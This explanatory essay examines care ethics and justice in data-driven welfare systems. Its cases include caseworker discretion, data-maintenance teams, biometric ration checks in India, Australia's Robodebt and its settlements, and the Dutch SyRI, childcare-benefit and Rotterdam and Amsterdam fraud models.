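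Staff preferred a simpler tool the agency had developed itself, called 7ei, for "seven essential ingredients". Teams score a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the caregiver's capacity, and track the scores over time. The tool does not try to predict outcomes. The agency backed it with training, specialist supervision and regular meetings, so staff may have valued the time and support as much as the scoring. Saxena and Guha say that it led to better outcomes for some families, but they did not compare similar families with and without it. It also could not overcome every barrier, since a district attorney could still oppose returning a child because of a parent's past.

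### Deciding what to ask and what to predict

The trouble with CANS arose largely because one set of answers served several purposes. Toronto's homelessness services have a similar difficulty. For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) visited eight service providers there over three months, interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours. They found that when staff ask questions at intake, they want to match people with a suitable bed or service, to respect their privacy and their right to describe themselves, and to record identities so that the city can prioritize groups such as Indigenous people. Moon and colleagues regard all three as forms of care, but the aims often conflict.

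Shelters cannot see one another's records. One worker defended this because it gives each new arrival a fresh start, but it also means people have to answer the same questions repeatedly. People who ring the central call centre usually have to ring again because no bed is free, and a day later they must answer the main questions again. Answering questions about race and gender can help a person get priority for housing, but the questions frustrate people who just want somewhere to sleep. One worker recalled an angry white man who said he was black. The city trains staff to write down what people tell them, so one person can appear in the database with several races or genders.

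Another client came to a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling with the stairs, and said that they had no medical issues. The workers recorded this answer so that the client could rest, and left the subject for a housing worker to raise later. This met the client's most urgent need and respected their wishes, but it created a record that was probably wrong. The city allows for this by treating intake as the start of a relationship and telling staff to update the form as people become more willing to talk, but a model trained on the first entries would use data that lists the client as having no medical issues.

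In 2021, a regional health and social care organisation in Finland began testing a model built on records of this kind. The model used the health and social service histories of a child and the child's parents to estimate the risk that, months or more later, the child would need an emergency placement or be taken into care. If the family consented, the caseworker could see whether the risk was elevated and which factors had contributed. A researcher carried out 12 interviews with professionals, some before the trial and some after.

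The caseworkers treated a prediction as a fact about the tool, not as knowledge about the family, and they could show it to clients and ask them about it. One compared this to going through a bank statement with someone who had gambled away their money. The caseworkers also hoped the tool would find important information scattered across years of records. A parent's positive drug test, for instance, could lead to a conversation about risks to the child. But one caseworker meeting a family about a child's behaviour was shown years of the mother's health history and saw no reason to have it.

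These interviews are useful evidence of what caseworkers want from a prediction, but they cannot show whether the model was accurate or made any child safer. The families' consent is also hard to interpret, because parents may not feel free to refuse when child welfare staff are already assessing them.

### When discretion helps and when it hides unfairness

In most of these places, someone got better help because a caseworker went beyond the routine. Discretion is easiest to defend when the caseworker adds a fact, an explanation or more time, and others can still check the decision. The Red Cross worker who listened to the tortured woman sent her to a legal counsellor rather than deciding her case, and the immigration service then assessed the new evidence. The Danish consultant who logged phone calls as in-person interviews at least added a note, so a later reader could see what she had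 done.

Unequal treatment is much harder to detect when caseworkers alter the record without leaving a trace. If two foster children in Wisconsin have the same needs, but only one has foster parents who bargain over the scores, that child's file will show greater needs and the foster parents will receive more money. A reviewer who compared the two files would conclude that the children's needs differed. In Toronto, some workers who had forgotten to ask a question recorded that the client had not answered it, which made the omission look like the client's.

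Caseworkers' impressions can also enter the data as if they were facts about the client. A job consultant may see missing teeth as a sign of a health problem, or may just think less of someone who cannot afford a dentist. Saxena and Guha mention another child welfare assessment in which one of the strongest predictors of maltreatment was how well parents cooperated with the agency. Caseworkers scored this without input from the parents, so a family that got on badly with its caseworker could appear more dangerous.

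People can receive unequal treatment even if no caseworker has favourites. Moon and colleagues watched six shelter intakes by six workers, and each worker conducted the intake differently. Two of the six shelters they visited used semi-private rooms, while staff at others asked about people's health and drug use in places such as a dining hall or an open area by the entrance. Shelters with more staff also had more time to build trust. Residents of those shelters may therefore have fuller files, and a city that used the files to allocate housing could unintentionally favour them.

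In the Danish asylum study, some of the best help was also the least dependable. A Refugee Council counsellor obtained a family reunification permit for a mother who might otherwise have lost contact with her child. This was possible because a Red Cross worker had built a good relationship with the municipality. The counsellor admitted that she and the Red Cross worker had both gone beyond their roles, and said that such cases were rare and depended on a few enthusiasts. A mother with a less enthusiastic care worker might have had to leave the country without her child. In Tronto's terms, the care-giving was excellent, but there was no "caring with", because nobody in the same position could count on such help.

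To learn how often discretion leads to unequal treatment, researchers would need statistical tests on large numbers of similar cases.

### What claimants say

None of these researchers interviewed claimants about whether they felt cared for, but asylum seekers spoke at the meetings the Danish researcher attended. One cried because they had given their fingerprints without understanding what this would mean for their case. The counsellor could only reply that it made no difference whether they had known.

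*The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's qualitative study of work and income benefits in Rotterdam, covers claimants more fully. She examines the experiences of benefit recipients, frontline officials and the municipal government, as well as the legal and institutional framework. She begins with the *Black Book of Welfare Abuses*, a collection of recipients' bad experiences that a municipal committee discussed in December 2021. Five recipients spoke at the meeting, including Ceylan, the woman who wanted claimants to see everything the municipality held about them.

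Ceylan called benefits a trap that people leave more damaged than when they entered. She described three officials arriving at a home and searching everything from the bedroom to the laundry basket. She did not know what the municipality was doing with claimants' data, but suspected it was using the data to "frame" them.

A book of abuses cannot show how common such experiences are, but staff elsewhere confirm some of the complaints. Kersing cites earlier research in which Dutch recipients said that their municipality kept asking for the same information, and Toronto staff described the same problem. Kersing adds that recipients often do not know that municipalities collect and use their data, and often lack the knowledge and resources to challenge a decision.

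Kersing criticises studies that judge digital welfare mainly by how convenient an application is to use. In Rotterdam, a person's first contact with the benefits office is now an online form instead of a meeting, and later conversations largely involve checking information, filling gaps and correcting mistakes. A claimant might find the form easy but still feel that nobody at the office knows her.

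Kersing argues that digital welfare cannot be just unless claimants' experiences are a permanent part of how governments design, introduce and evaluate it. Ceylan's statement illustrates what officials could learn. She accepted that they need to check information, but she objected to the disrespectful way they did it and to the amount of physical and digital checking. Training officials to be kinder would address only the first complaint.

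## Studies of the people who maintain welfare data

Ceylan complained about officials who question claimants and search their homes. Other staff, whom claimants seldom meet, look for gaps and errors in the records these officials produce. Some scholars call this work a form of care, building on Fisher and Tronto's definition, which covers care for things as well as people. Caring for a record can mean noticing that it is wrong, taking responsibility for it, knowing how to correct it and checking that the correction worked.

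Some of the early evidence came from outside welfare. For *Caring for data* (Pinel, Prainsack and McKevitt, 2020), one of the three researchers spent six months in a British genetics laboratory that studies twins. Staff there put time, knowledge and feeling into the laboratory's database, and felt responsible for its growth. This may not apply to welfare work, because the laboratory's scientists needed the data for their own research. A social worker who fills in an evaluation form for head office may never see the results, and so has less reason to become attached to the data.

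### When staff look after data

Two researchers in Germany studied why public employees put effort into data they did not ask for. They use the term "data care arrangement" for the combination of people, software, routines and organisational goals that keeps a dataset in good order. Their first case was the youth welfare service of a large city, where fieldwork ran for 11 months between 2020 and 2022.

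The service had introduced a compulsory evaluation tool, which the researchers call IMPACT, to record whether its help to families had worked. The tool had fields for the views of the social worker, the young person, the parents and the organisation providing the help. Managers valued these data highly because they hoped to use them to defend rising costs. A statistician warned that the finance department might otherwise link budgets to measured impact. But nobody had decided who would send out the forms or enter the replies, and a local head of service admitted that these questions were "not on the agenda at the moment".

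Many social workers entered their own assessment and left the family's fields blank. Others posted questionnaires to everyone in advance and chased the replies, so that a contentious form would not disrupt the care planning conference. Families and professionals meet at this conference to discuss help for the family, and it is often tense. Some social workers entered nothing. Fewer than half the cases had any data, and one manager compared the result to Swiss cheese. Social workers who ignored IMPACT still took care over assessments and care plans, which they regarded as closer to their real work. *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Canadian child welfare and homelessness organisations.

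The German researchers found more complete data in schools. Between 2018 and 2022, they interviewed staff at eight secondary schools and four state education ministries about cancelled lessons, among other things. A timetable planner has to record a teacher's absence anyway, to find a substitute and tell families. At one school, pupils could see that sport was cancelled on Thursday but not which teacher was away. School managers then prepare separate figures for the ministry. In one state, they discuss the figures among themselves before sending them every Friday, and after a bad week they get a phone call asking why.

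The researchers conclude that people must see value in data before they will care for it, but that seeing value is not enough. IMPACT's managers were enthusiastic, but it lacked staff time and a workable routine. The comparison cannot show which of these mattered most, since a cancelled lesson is much easier to record than the effect of family counselling. The ministry's phone calls give schools a reason to check their figures, but also a reason to make them look better, so the more complete dataset is not necessarily the more accurate one.

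### A Finnish data team and its robot

In Finland, 21 regional bodies called wellbeing services counties took over health, social and rescue services in 2023. For *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, Alastalo and Lehto followed a county team whose main job is looking after data. They observed more than 70 weekly meetings and did 15 interviews. The team had about ten members, all women and mostly over 50. Roughly half had trained in healthcare, for instance as nurses or midwives, and the rest had mostly been administrators such as ward secretaries.

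The team compares reports to find missing and inconsistent entries, and it trains and advises the clinical staff who record the data. The county needs accurate entries to invoice correctly. It must also supply data to a national register that the state uses to allocate money between counties. Lehto warns that errors can bias decisions about funding and the allocation of care workers.

The same errors kept coming back despite decades of training and reminders. Under national guidelines, only the professional responsible for an entry may correct it, so the data team cannot fill in a missing diagnosis. Temporary doctors often left and lost access to the system before anyone found their mistakes. According to a colleague, the head of one group of doctors refused to correct his errors because he did not know how, did not want to learn and had no time. Alastalo and colleagues add that the software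 must be continually altered because of new laws and changes to the national recording guidelines.

In 2023 the county bought a software robot, a program that repeats simple office tasks by following fixed rules. This one uses no AI. Senior managers had asked staff to consider automating "some process in some manner", and the county chose to automate one small part of the team's checking. A checklist scans the patient records every day for errors such as a missing reason for a visit. Each Sunday the robot emails the staff who made errors, with a count and a request to correct them.

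The email could not include a link to the faulty entry because an outside company supplied the robot, and the county understood data protection law to mean that the robot must not handle personal data. A nurse who received the message had to look up her errors in the checklist and then find them in the patient record system. Staff who needed help asked the data team or one of the "main users", colleagues who support the system alongside their ordinary jobs. One main user described the role as the "robot's robot". Alastalo and Lehto accept that the restriction was partly beneficial because it protected patients' privacy.

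The robot also broke down, once for three weeks, and sent no alert when it did. Staff then wrote the reminders themselves. They named the robot Ruttunen, which sounds like a Finnish surname and means "dented".

The robot's lack of authority caused more trouble than its breakdowns. Doctors could ignore its emails as easily as they had ignored the data team's. In October 2023, the team's manager wrote a furious but friendly letter on the robot's behalf, after asking two top managers to approve it. Senior management later decided that clinical supervisors should get the errors corrected. The team's manager said that in practice the supervisors had no time, so the task fell to the main users. Although errors put its funding at risk, the county spent nothing on improving the robot because it was about to buy a new patient record system.

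The team saw no significant fall in errors, but Alastalo and Lehto give no error counts and had no similar unit without a robot for comparison. Errors might have risen further without the robot. Some units found the reminders useful, and the team's manager thought the robot had at least drawn attention to record-keeping. The evidence that the robot created work is stronger, because staff could describe the extra enquiries and emails. In terms of Tronto's phases of care, the software took over part of the noticing, but somebody still had to accept responsibility for each error, know the right entry and have permission to make it.

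### Work that employers treat as women's

In *Gendered data work practices and the struggle for recognition*, Alastalo and Lehto (2025) argue that the team's position was also weak because data work has become feminised, meaning that people have come to see it as women's work and give it the lower status that such work often has. The women's team trained staff and checked entries, while a mostly male technical team, known as the "IT boys", wrote code and maintained the systems that move the data. The women's work has no formal qualification, and they held the lowest job title in IT, which did not reflect how demanding their work was.

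Pinel and colleagues saw something similar in the genetics laboratory, where data care brought different formal and informal rewards from other work. A scientist who drew an organisation chart for the visiting researcher put the nurses and data-entry staff who built the database under "Non-research".

The studies cover only two workplaces, and neither isolates the effect of gender. The Finnish team's work was also fairly new, lacked a qualification and took place out of patients' sight, any of which could lower its status. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare job grades across many teams, including some made up of men. The causes may also be connected, since an employer who assumes that former nurses and secretaries will pick up the work has little reason to create a qualification for it.

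### Children's fingerprints and other unpaid work

Some of the people who keep welfare data systems running are unpaid. India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Since late 2015, shops in the state of Rajasthan have had to check customers' identities against Aadhaar, the national biometric database, usually with a fingerprint. Mudliar found in *Whither Humane Computer Interaction?* that the monthly check disregarded adults' time, dignity and privacy, and that some adults passed the task to their children.

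Fingerprint scanners often fail for older people and manual workers. Children's fingerprints match more easily, and children are more willing to interrupt their day, so some miss school to stand in the queue. Families sometimes add a child to the grandparents' ration card so that the child can give the fingerprint. The state offered a one-time password by phone instead, but several shopkeepers refused to use it because officials treated frequent use as a sign of fraud. Officials have dropped that suspicion since the pandemic, but many families have no stable phone number for receiving the password. Some officials told Mudliar that families with children could overcome the problem of failed fingerprints.

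Mudliar watched 178 people authenticate at shops in ten villages, and 42 of them were children, the youngest aged six. She then requested the state's records under India's right to information law and received them after eight months of applications and appeals. The records linked children to only about 0.5 per cent of transactions. Her villages may have been unusual, and the records contain obvious mistakes, including negative ages, but her count clearly cannot be used as an estimate for the whole state.

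The records also suggest that the poorest families rely on children most. In 2018 the percentage linked to children was 18.58 for one category of very poor household and 1.47 for households above the poverty line. The figure for every category is higher than the statewide average of 0.5 per cent, so the category figures must have been calculated on a different base. They are therefore more reliable for showing that poor children do more of this work than for showing how much more.

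A newer check removes even this workaround for families. Since July 2025, people who use India's nutrition programme for mothers and young children have had to pass a face scan, and nobody else can take the scan for a pregnant woman. By the end of 2025, nearly half of those eligible had not received rations through the system, according to government data in BOOM's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*.

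When a check fails, other people may have to provide the care that the benefit used to pay for. Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights* describes a frail woman, Ramlal, who had lived independently and cooked her own rations. She lost her pension after missing a yearly biometric check, and her ration card disappeared from the system. A neighbour took her in until he had to leave the village for work, and then another household took over. A volunteer who spends an afternoon helping someone fill in an online claim form is also making up for a system the claimant cannot use alone. An agency that counts only its own staff hours leaves out this help and will record a saving in both cases.

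### How a remark becomes data

Most welfare data start with something small, such as an answer given during an appointment. In a doctoral thesis on Swedish public care, the political scientist Petter Falk traced what happens to these data. Karlstad University's announcement of his thesis defence, *Disputation i statsvetenskap*, describes a social worker nodding while a client's worries enter the record "one keystroke at a time". A single entry has little effect beyond that client's case, but once thousands have accumulated, the organisation treats them as knowledge about its clients and uses them to make decisions and plan new data systems.

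In an interview that Karlstad University published in 2024, Falk says that many nurses and social workers shrugged at his findings because they "already knew" that their entries do not always represent a person's situation fairly. Their organisations relied on the data anyway. He considers this a democratic risk, because data change how the state sees people without political debate. He also describes a "datafied gaze", a habit of looking for new ways to turn meetings with clients into data, whether or not clients have asked for it.

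Falk reports in *Assembeling Vulnerability* that more than 95 per cent of Sweden's municipal social services use SSBTEK, a system for sharing data between organisations. An official elsewhere can now read what a social worker typed without knowing her tone of voice, any doubts she had about the entry, or the questions she put off.

### Is care for data care for people?

Falk's findings point to a limit of data care. The Finnish checklist can detect a blank field or two reports that disagree, but not a plausible entry that is false. The record of the Toronto client who arrived from hospital and denied having any medical issues would pass. Pressure to fill every field could even make the data less accurate, if a busy doctor picks the first reason on the menu to stop the Sunday emails. Completeness is easier to measure than accuracy, and a team judged on completeness may neglect accuracy.

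Accurate records can still make a large difference to a claimant's income, so caring for the record is practically the same task here as caring for the person. One employer mistakenly reported £12,723 as a month's pay, and somebody who spots such an error and gets it corrected protects the claimant's income. Even £100 of wages reported by mistake can cost a Universal Credit claimant £55 that month.

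Suppose a conscientious data officer notices that work coaches often leave the field for job-search hours blank. She retrains them and patiently chases the gaps until the field is nearly always full. Managers can then produce a weekly list of everyone who fell short, and officials use it to refer people for sanctions sooner. Every figure is correct, including the one for the invented claimant whose bad back kept him from completing his 35 hours. The officer has been attentive, responsible and competent, and her work has helped officials punish claimants more efficiently.

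A more complete record might have saved him if somebody had maintained the note about his back as carefully as the number of hours. The German research suggests why this may not happen. Staff maintain data that their organisation values and makes room for, and an office under pressure to enforce conditions will value the hours. Claimants are therefore affected both by which facts the office chooses to keep accurate and by how well it maintains them.

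Caring for people sometimes means collecting less data. The German social workers who kept the IMPACT form out of the conference were protecting a difficult conversation about a family's future. Those who entered nothing saved time for their cases, but their choice is harder to defend, because if nobody records whether help worked, the service may keep offering other families help that doesn't work.

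Data care is thus only sometimes care for the people recorded. Tronto's phase of care-receiving offers a practical test, because it requires the carer to find out from the recipient whether the help worked. This can't be learned from the database or a falling error count. The data officer would have to ask claimants how the fuller records had affected them, and have some power to change the list if they said it was hurting them.

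### What a justice framework would say

Someone applying a justice framework can describe the same labour without using the word "care". They would ask whether the Finnish women's job title and pay match the difficulty of their work, and who benefits from the women's accuracy. They would treat the unbudgeted hours as a burden that managers had shifted onto the German social workers. For the Indian children, they would ask whether the state may make a family's food depend on a check that takes a child out of school. These questions lead to specific remedies, such as regrading a job, paying for the hours or requiring shops to accept another proof of identity.

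Mudliar calls the children's work care work to make it visible. But when officials and engineers tell her that she is reading too much into an ordinary household chore, she replies mainly with points about justice, which would matter just as much if nobody called the work care. Village teachers complain that children regularly miss school to do it, and the poorest children appear to do the most.

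The language of care is more useful for understanding what the work involves. A manager who has watched the team would know that data checking takes familiarity with clinical work and the patience to explain the same rule again, as well as sending reminders. A manager who thinks of it only as a series of reminders will expect a robot to do it, as the Finnish county did. Care ethics also directs attention to the person each record describes, whom a dispute about the data team's pay could easily leave out.

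Calling this work "care" also carries risks. The word can make a database sound kind when officials use the database to cut people's payments. It can also encourage an employer to rely on workers' devotion instead of paying for the work, which is Bubeck's worry about care in families. The Finnish team's manager praised her staff for a "tremendously good job" and, in the same meeting, left them responsible for tracking the errors that doctors would not correct.

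## Court cases, inquiries and audits of welfare systems

The Finnish data team could see which entries were wrong but could not make a doctor correct them. Courts can order a whole agency to change its practices, and an inquiry or audit can pressure it to do so.

The best-known cases are a poor sample of welfare systems. Investigators mostly pick systems that seem to have gone wrong, so the cases show how systems fail but not how often. Access also affects which systems they examine. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, contacted dozens of cities about their fraud models, and only Rotterdam handed over enough to examine a model in detail. Cities that open their files may differ from those that refuse. In a Dutch chapter in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) list eight government systems that they regard as discriminatory. Such a list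 can't provide a failure rate, because it leaves out systems that work well and harmful ones that nobody has discovered.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, calculated welfare debts by averaging income, without machine learning. It spread the earnings in a person's tax records evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had told the benefits agency at the time. If the averaged figure suggested an overpayment, the person got a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If they did not explain the difference, the system used the averaged figure to calculate a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021), the judge who approved a first settlement, noted that people often had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

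By law, however, the benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, ignores the first $100 of earnings and falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then stops work to study, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings.

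| | Her actual position while claiming | Her position after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $1,950 |

The computer would calculate an overpayment of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, had a similar year, with six months of full-time work followed by study.

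Averaging can also overstate an entitlement. Under the same rules, someone who claims all year and earns nothing one fortnight and $800 the next should get $600 and then $250, an average of $425. Averaging their income would put the entitlement at $450 a fortnight, so a correctly paid claimant would seem to have been underpaid. The method is reliable only for steady earners, and there were few. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the later inquiry and reported on Austaxpolicy that, among people on the main benefits who had any income, the share with stable income over the year ranged from under 3 per cent for youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments.

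According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By May 2017 a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the government neither changed the scheme nor asked a court to settle the question. It conceded Amato's case in November 2019 and began refunding the money in 2020. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million and a declaration that a debt was invalid if it rested on averaged tax data with no other evidence of steady earnings.

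A rights analysis therefore identified the central wrong, that the state had demanded money without a legal basis, and it produced the refunds. A fairness audit could easily have missed this. If averaging had wronged the same share of men and women, or of each ethnic group, the scheme would have passed a test of equal error rates. Checking a few dozen files by hand would have been more useful, because an auditor would have had to compare people with steady and irregular earnings, and so would have needed to know already that the pattern of earnings mattered.

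### What the inquiry and the second settlement added

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog, quotes a passage on the different mindsets people bring to welfare policy. One is to recognise that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives. Care ethicists also start from the idea that dependence is an ordinary part of life.

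Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address concerns a care ethicist would raise. The commission recommended that the agency record circumstances that make it hard for someone to respond to a compliance check, that markers of vulnerability not expire automatically, and that staff talk to the person before removing one. It also recommended more social workers and more face-to-face help. It wanted senior executives to spend time serving the public, which would reduce what Tronto calls privileged irresponsibility. Other recommendations belong to a justice framework, such as those for a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, the release of algorithms for expert scrutiny, and a body with power to audit them. Unlike a court order, the recommendations do not bind the government.

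The inquiry also unexpectedly strengthened the legal case. In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff up" over a conspiracy. The commission then made thousands of documents public. Beach (2026), the judge in the second settlement, quotes its account of them in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need legislation. The proposal prepared for Cabinet by early March stated that no legislation would be needed, and did not mention averaging.

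Two people affected by the scheme used the documents to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or did not care whether they were, and were at least reckless about the harm. The parties settled after mediation in July 2025, and Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. On top of the earlier sum, the government must pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Because the claim never went to trial, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

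About 125,000 people registered, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government wrongly recovered money from them, or A$1,000 if it did not but they can show that the demand caused them loss. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Payments after individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended, according to Services Australia's page *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026.

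The settlement also compensates only some harms. People who answered the first letter, found their old payslips and turned out to owe money get nothing, because the government eventually calculated their debts lawfully. A care ethicist could still object to how the agency treated them, since a frightening letter and a search through years of paperwork can harm someone whether or not they owe anything. But the new settlement does recognise some harm to relationships. Beach noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected with a Robodebt demand. Those close to them can now claim if the demand materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

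According to SBS, the commission preferred raising the rate of welfare payments to creating a new compensation scheme, which it thought would be too complex. Higher payments would have helped people currently in need, including many whom Robodebt had not affected, but would have given nothing to a former claimant who had since found work. The choice was again between need and entitlement, because the public money could go to either group.

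### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian tribunals rejected income averaging early, but the Dutch courts were slow to protect parents who received childcare allowance. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance. If it suspected fraud or found that a parent had missed a payment or document, it could demand the whole year's money back, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

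Van Schie and colleagues write that the authority mistakenly accused thousands of families of fraud and explicitly targeted people with a non-Western migrant background, many of them Dutch citizens. It used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to select parents for investigation. Critics, including the data protection authority, objected that the model used income and whether a person was a Dutch national. Lighthouse Reports cautions that it remains unclear how much the model contributed to the scandal.

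A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. This remedy came from political pressure after parents had lost in court for years, so legal rights alone had not protected them.

A fairness auditor would probably have objected to the use of nationality, but removing it would have left the worst part of the policy in place, because a family chosen at random would still have faced ruin over a missing receipt. A lawyer would treat the size of the penalty as a question of proportionality, while a care ethicist would say the failure began when officials saw that a family could not possibly repay and kept demanding the money.

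### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI ("system risk indication") let Dutch agencies combine their records to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. A model gave a person points for each warning sign, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, with more points for less likely signs. Analysts examined the cases above a cut-off and could issue a risk report, which agencies could use for two years. Nobody notified the person concerned. The law allowed so many categories of data that the court found it hard to imagine any personal information that would not qualify.

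The government had launched five SyRI projects since the law took effect and confirmed in court that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts. Civil rights groups and a trade union argued that this stigmatised everyone who lived there.

The court agreed with the government that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. But it ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the law did not reveal the warning signs, how the model worked or how anyone had validated it. Without this information, residents could not defend themselves against a risk report, and the court could not tell whether the model was biased. The court saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background, but did not find that this had happened.

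The ruling provided a rights remedy for a system that outsiders could not audit for fairness, but it had clear limits. The court did not order the government to disclose the models or delete the data, and it left the questions about the GDPR undecided. It also ruled that the claim by the national council that represents benefit clients was inadmissible. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case. But the judgment concerned the law "in its current form", so a more open system with tighter limits might be lawful even if it searched the same neighbourhoods. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* cites a later proposal that opponents called "Super-SyRI" and argues that challenging one system at a time leaves in place a political climate in which poor people and immigrants are treated as suspects.

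Between 2008 and 2014, 22 joint anti-fraud projects used SyRI or its forerunners, and most of the completed projects searched particular neighbourhoods. According to the judgment, a minister told parliament that such projects also offered "care and support to persons exhibiting care-avoiding behaviour". People who avoid services may well need help, but a fraud team is poorly suited to offer it, and the phrase "care-avoiding behaviour" treats their refusal as a symptom. Narayan's warning that the powerful can describe control as care fits this case. Tronto's test of responsiveness would require the officials to find out why people were avoiding them.

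### Rotterdam's model and migrant mothers

Rotterdam used its own fraud model from 2017 to 2021 on about 30,000 people receiving welfare. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model was trained on past investigations and combined 315 pieces of information about each person into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to supply documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

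The model was not very accurate. According to internal documents, it was 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21 per cent had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake. If the 50 per cent refers to the share of correct selections, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have broken a rule and 68 would not.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, as well as training data that the city had accidentally disclosed. The journalists made two copies of the data that differed in one characteristic. For example, everyone was a woman in one copy and a man in the other. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as those who spoke it well. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, a migrant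 mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Parents' share of the high scorers was about 1.7 times their share of the data as a whole. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the ratio fell to 1.09. Most of the difference came from information associated with parenthood, such as past relationships, so deleting the entry for children would have changed little.

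These tests measure selection rates. The city withheld the results of the investigations, so the journalists could not compare error rates to show whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. The training data also raised concerns. Age was by far the most important factor and young people scored highest, but the data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880.

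In a feminist analysis of the same model, Van Schie and colleagues argue that its problems are much older than the software. Welfare states long judged mothers by how closely they matched the ideal of a family with a male breadwinner. In the Netherlands, publicly funded research in the 1970s linked Surinamese and Antillean family life with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Later policy made support depend more on paid work, while public debate cast migrant women as passive and poorly integrated. Van Schie and colleagues found traces of these ideas in the city's list of indicators, which included a woman's age when she first gave birth, her number of children and the length of her relationship. Almost none of the indicators described conduct that could amount to fraud.

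In 2021 the city removed sex and spoken Dutch from the list of variables, but kept age at first birth and number of children. Someone who checked only for forbidden variables might have approved the change, but a reader who knew the history would ask why a fraud office needed to know when a woman had her first baby. Van Schie and colleagues add that officials can examine a list in this way before a system affects anyone, whereas statistical tests often have to wait until it is running.

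Their method also has weaknesses. The city's list ranks indicators by how much they affect the scores but does not show whether each one raises or lowers them, so the journalists' experiments were needed to show that migrant mothers scored high. The history helps explain why family life seemed relevant to fraud, but it cannot establish what the people who chose the indicators were thinking.

From the standpoint of care, the most troubling feature is that the model could use things a person might disclose to get help as signs of fraud. Caseworkers had recorded financial trouble, psychological problems and reasons for missing appointments. Missing comments could also affect the score. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and in the journalists' profile of a migrant worker, the lack of comments slightly raised the score. A claimant who learned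 how the model used these records would have good reason to tell her caseworker less.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 because of its own tests, not a lawsuit. The tests found bias that the city could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. The city's code had included a check for unequal selection from the start, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. Suspending the model spared future claimants, but does not by itself reopen the investigations of people it had already flagged.

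That outcome depended on more than the size of the gap. The British model for Universal Credit advances had a gap between non-UK and UK nationals about as large as the gap in Rotterdam's model between people with poor and good Dutch, but the British government judged the overall concern minimal. A mistaken flag in Britain usually meant a short delay, whereas in Rotterdam it could lead to a home search.

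### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, a model that marked which new welfare applications were worth investigating. Rotterdam had used 315 pieces of data. Smart Check used 15, and an employee checked each result, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl. The city revised the model after tests showed bias, then tried it on real applications for several months in 2023.

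The city reports on its openresearch.amsterdam project page that, in the pilot, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of their project, journalists who obtained the pilot data concluded that some biases remained, including one against women. The city dropped the system.

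Both accounts could be accurate, because a short pilot can find a gap without showing that it is more than chance. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of 100 honest women and 6 of 100 honest men. The gap is 4 percentage points, but its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is about 3.8 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To get a clear answer, an agency may therefore have to expose many more people to a system that could be treating them unfairly.

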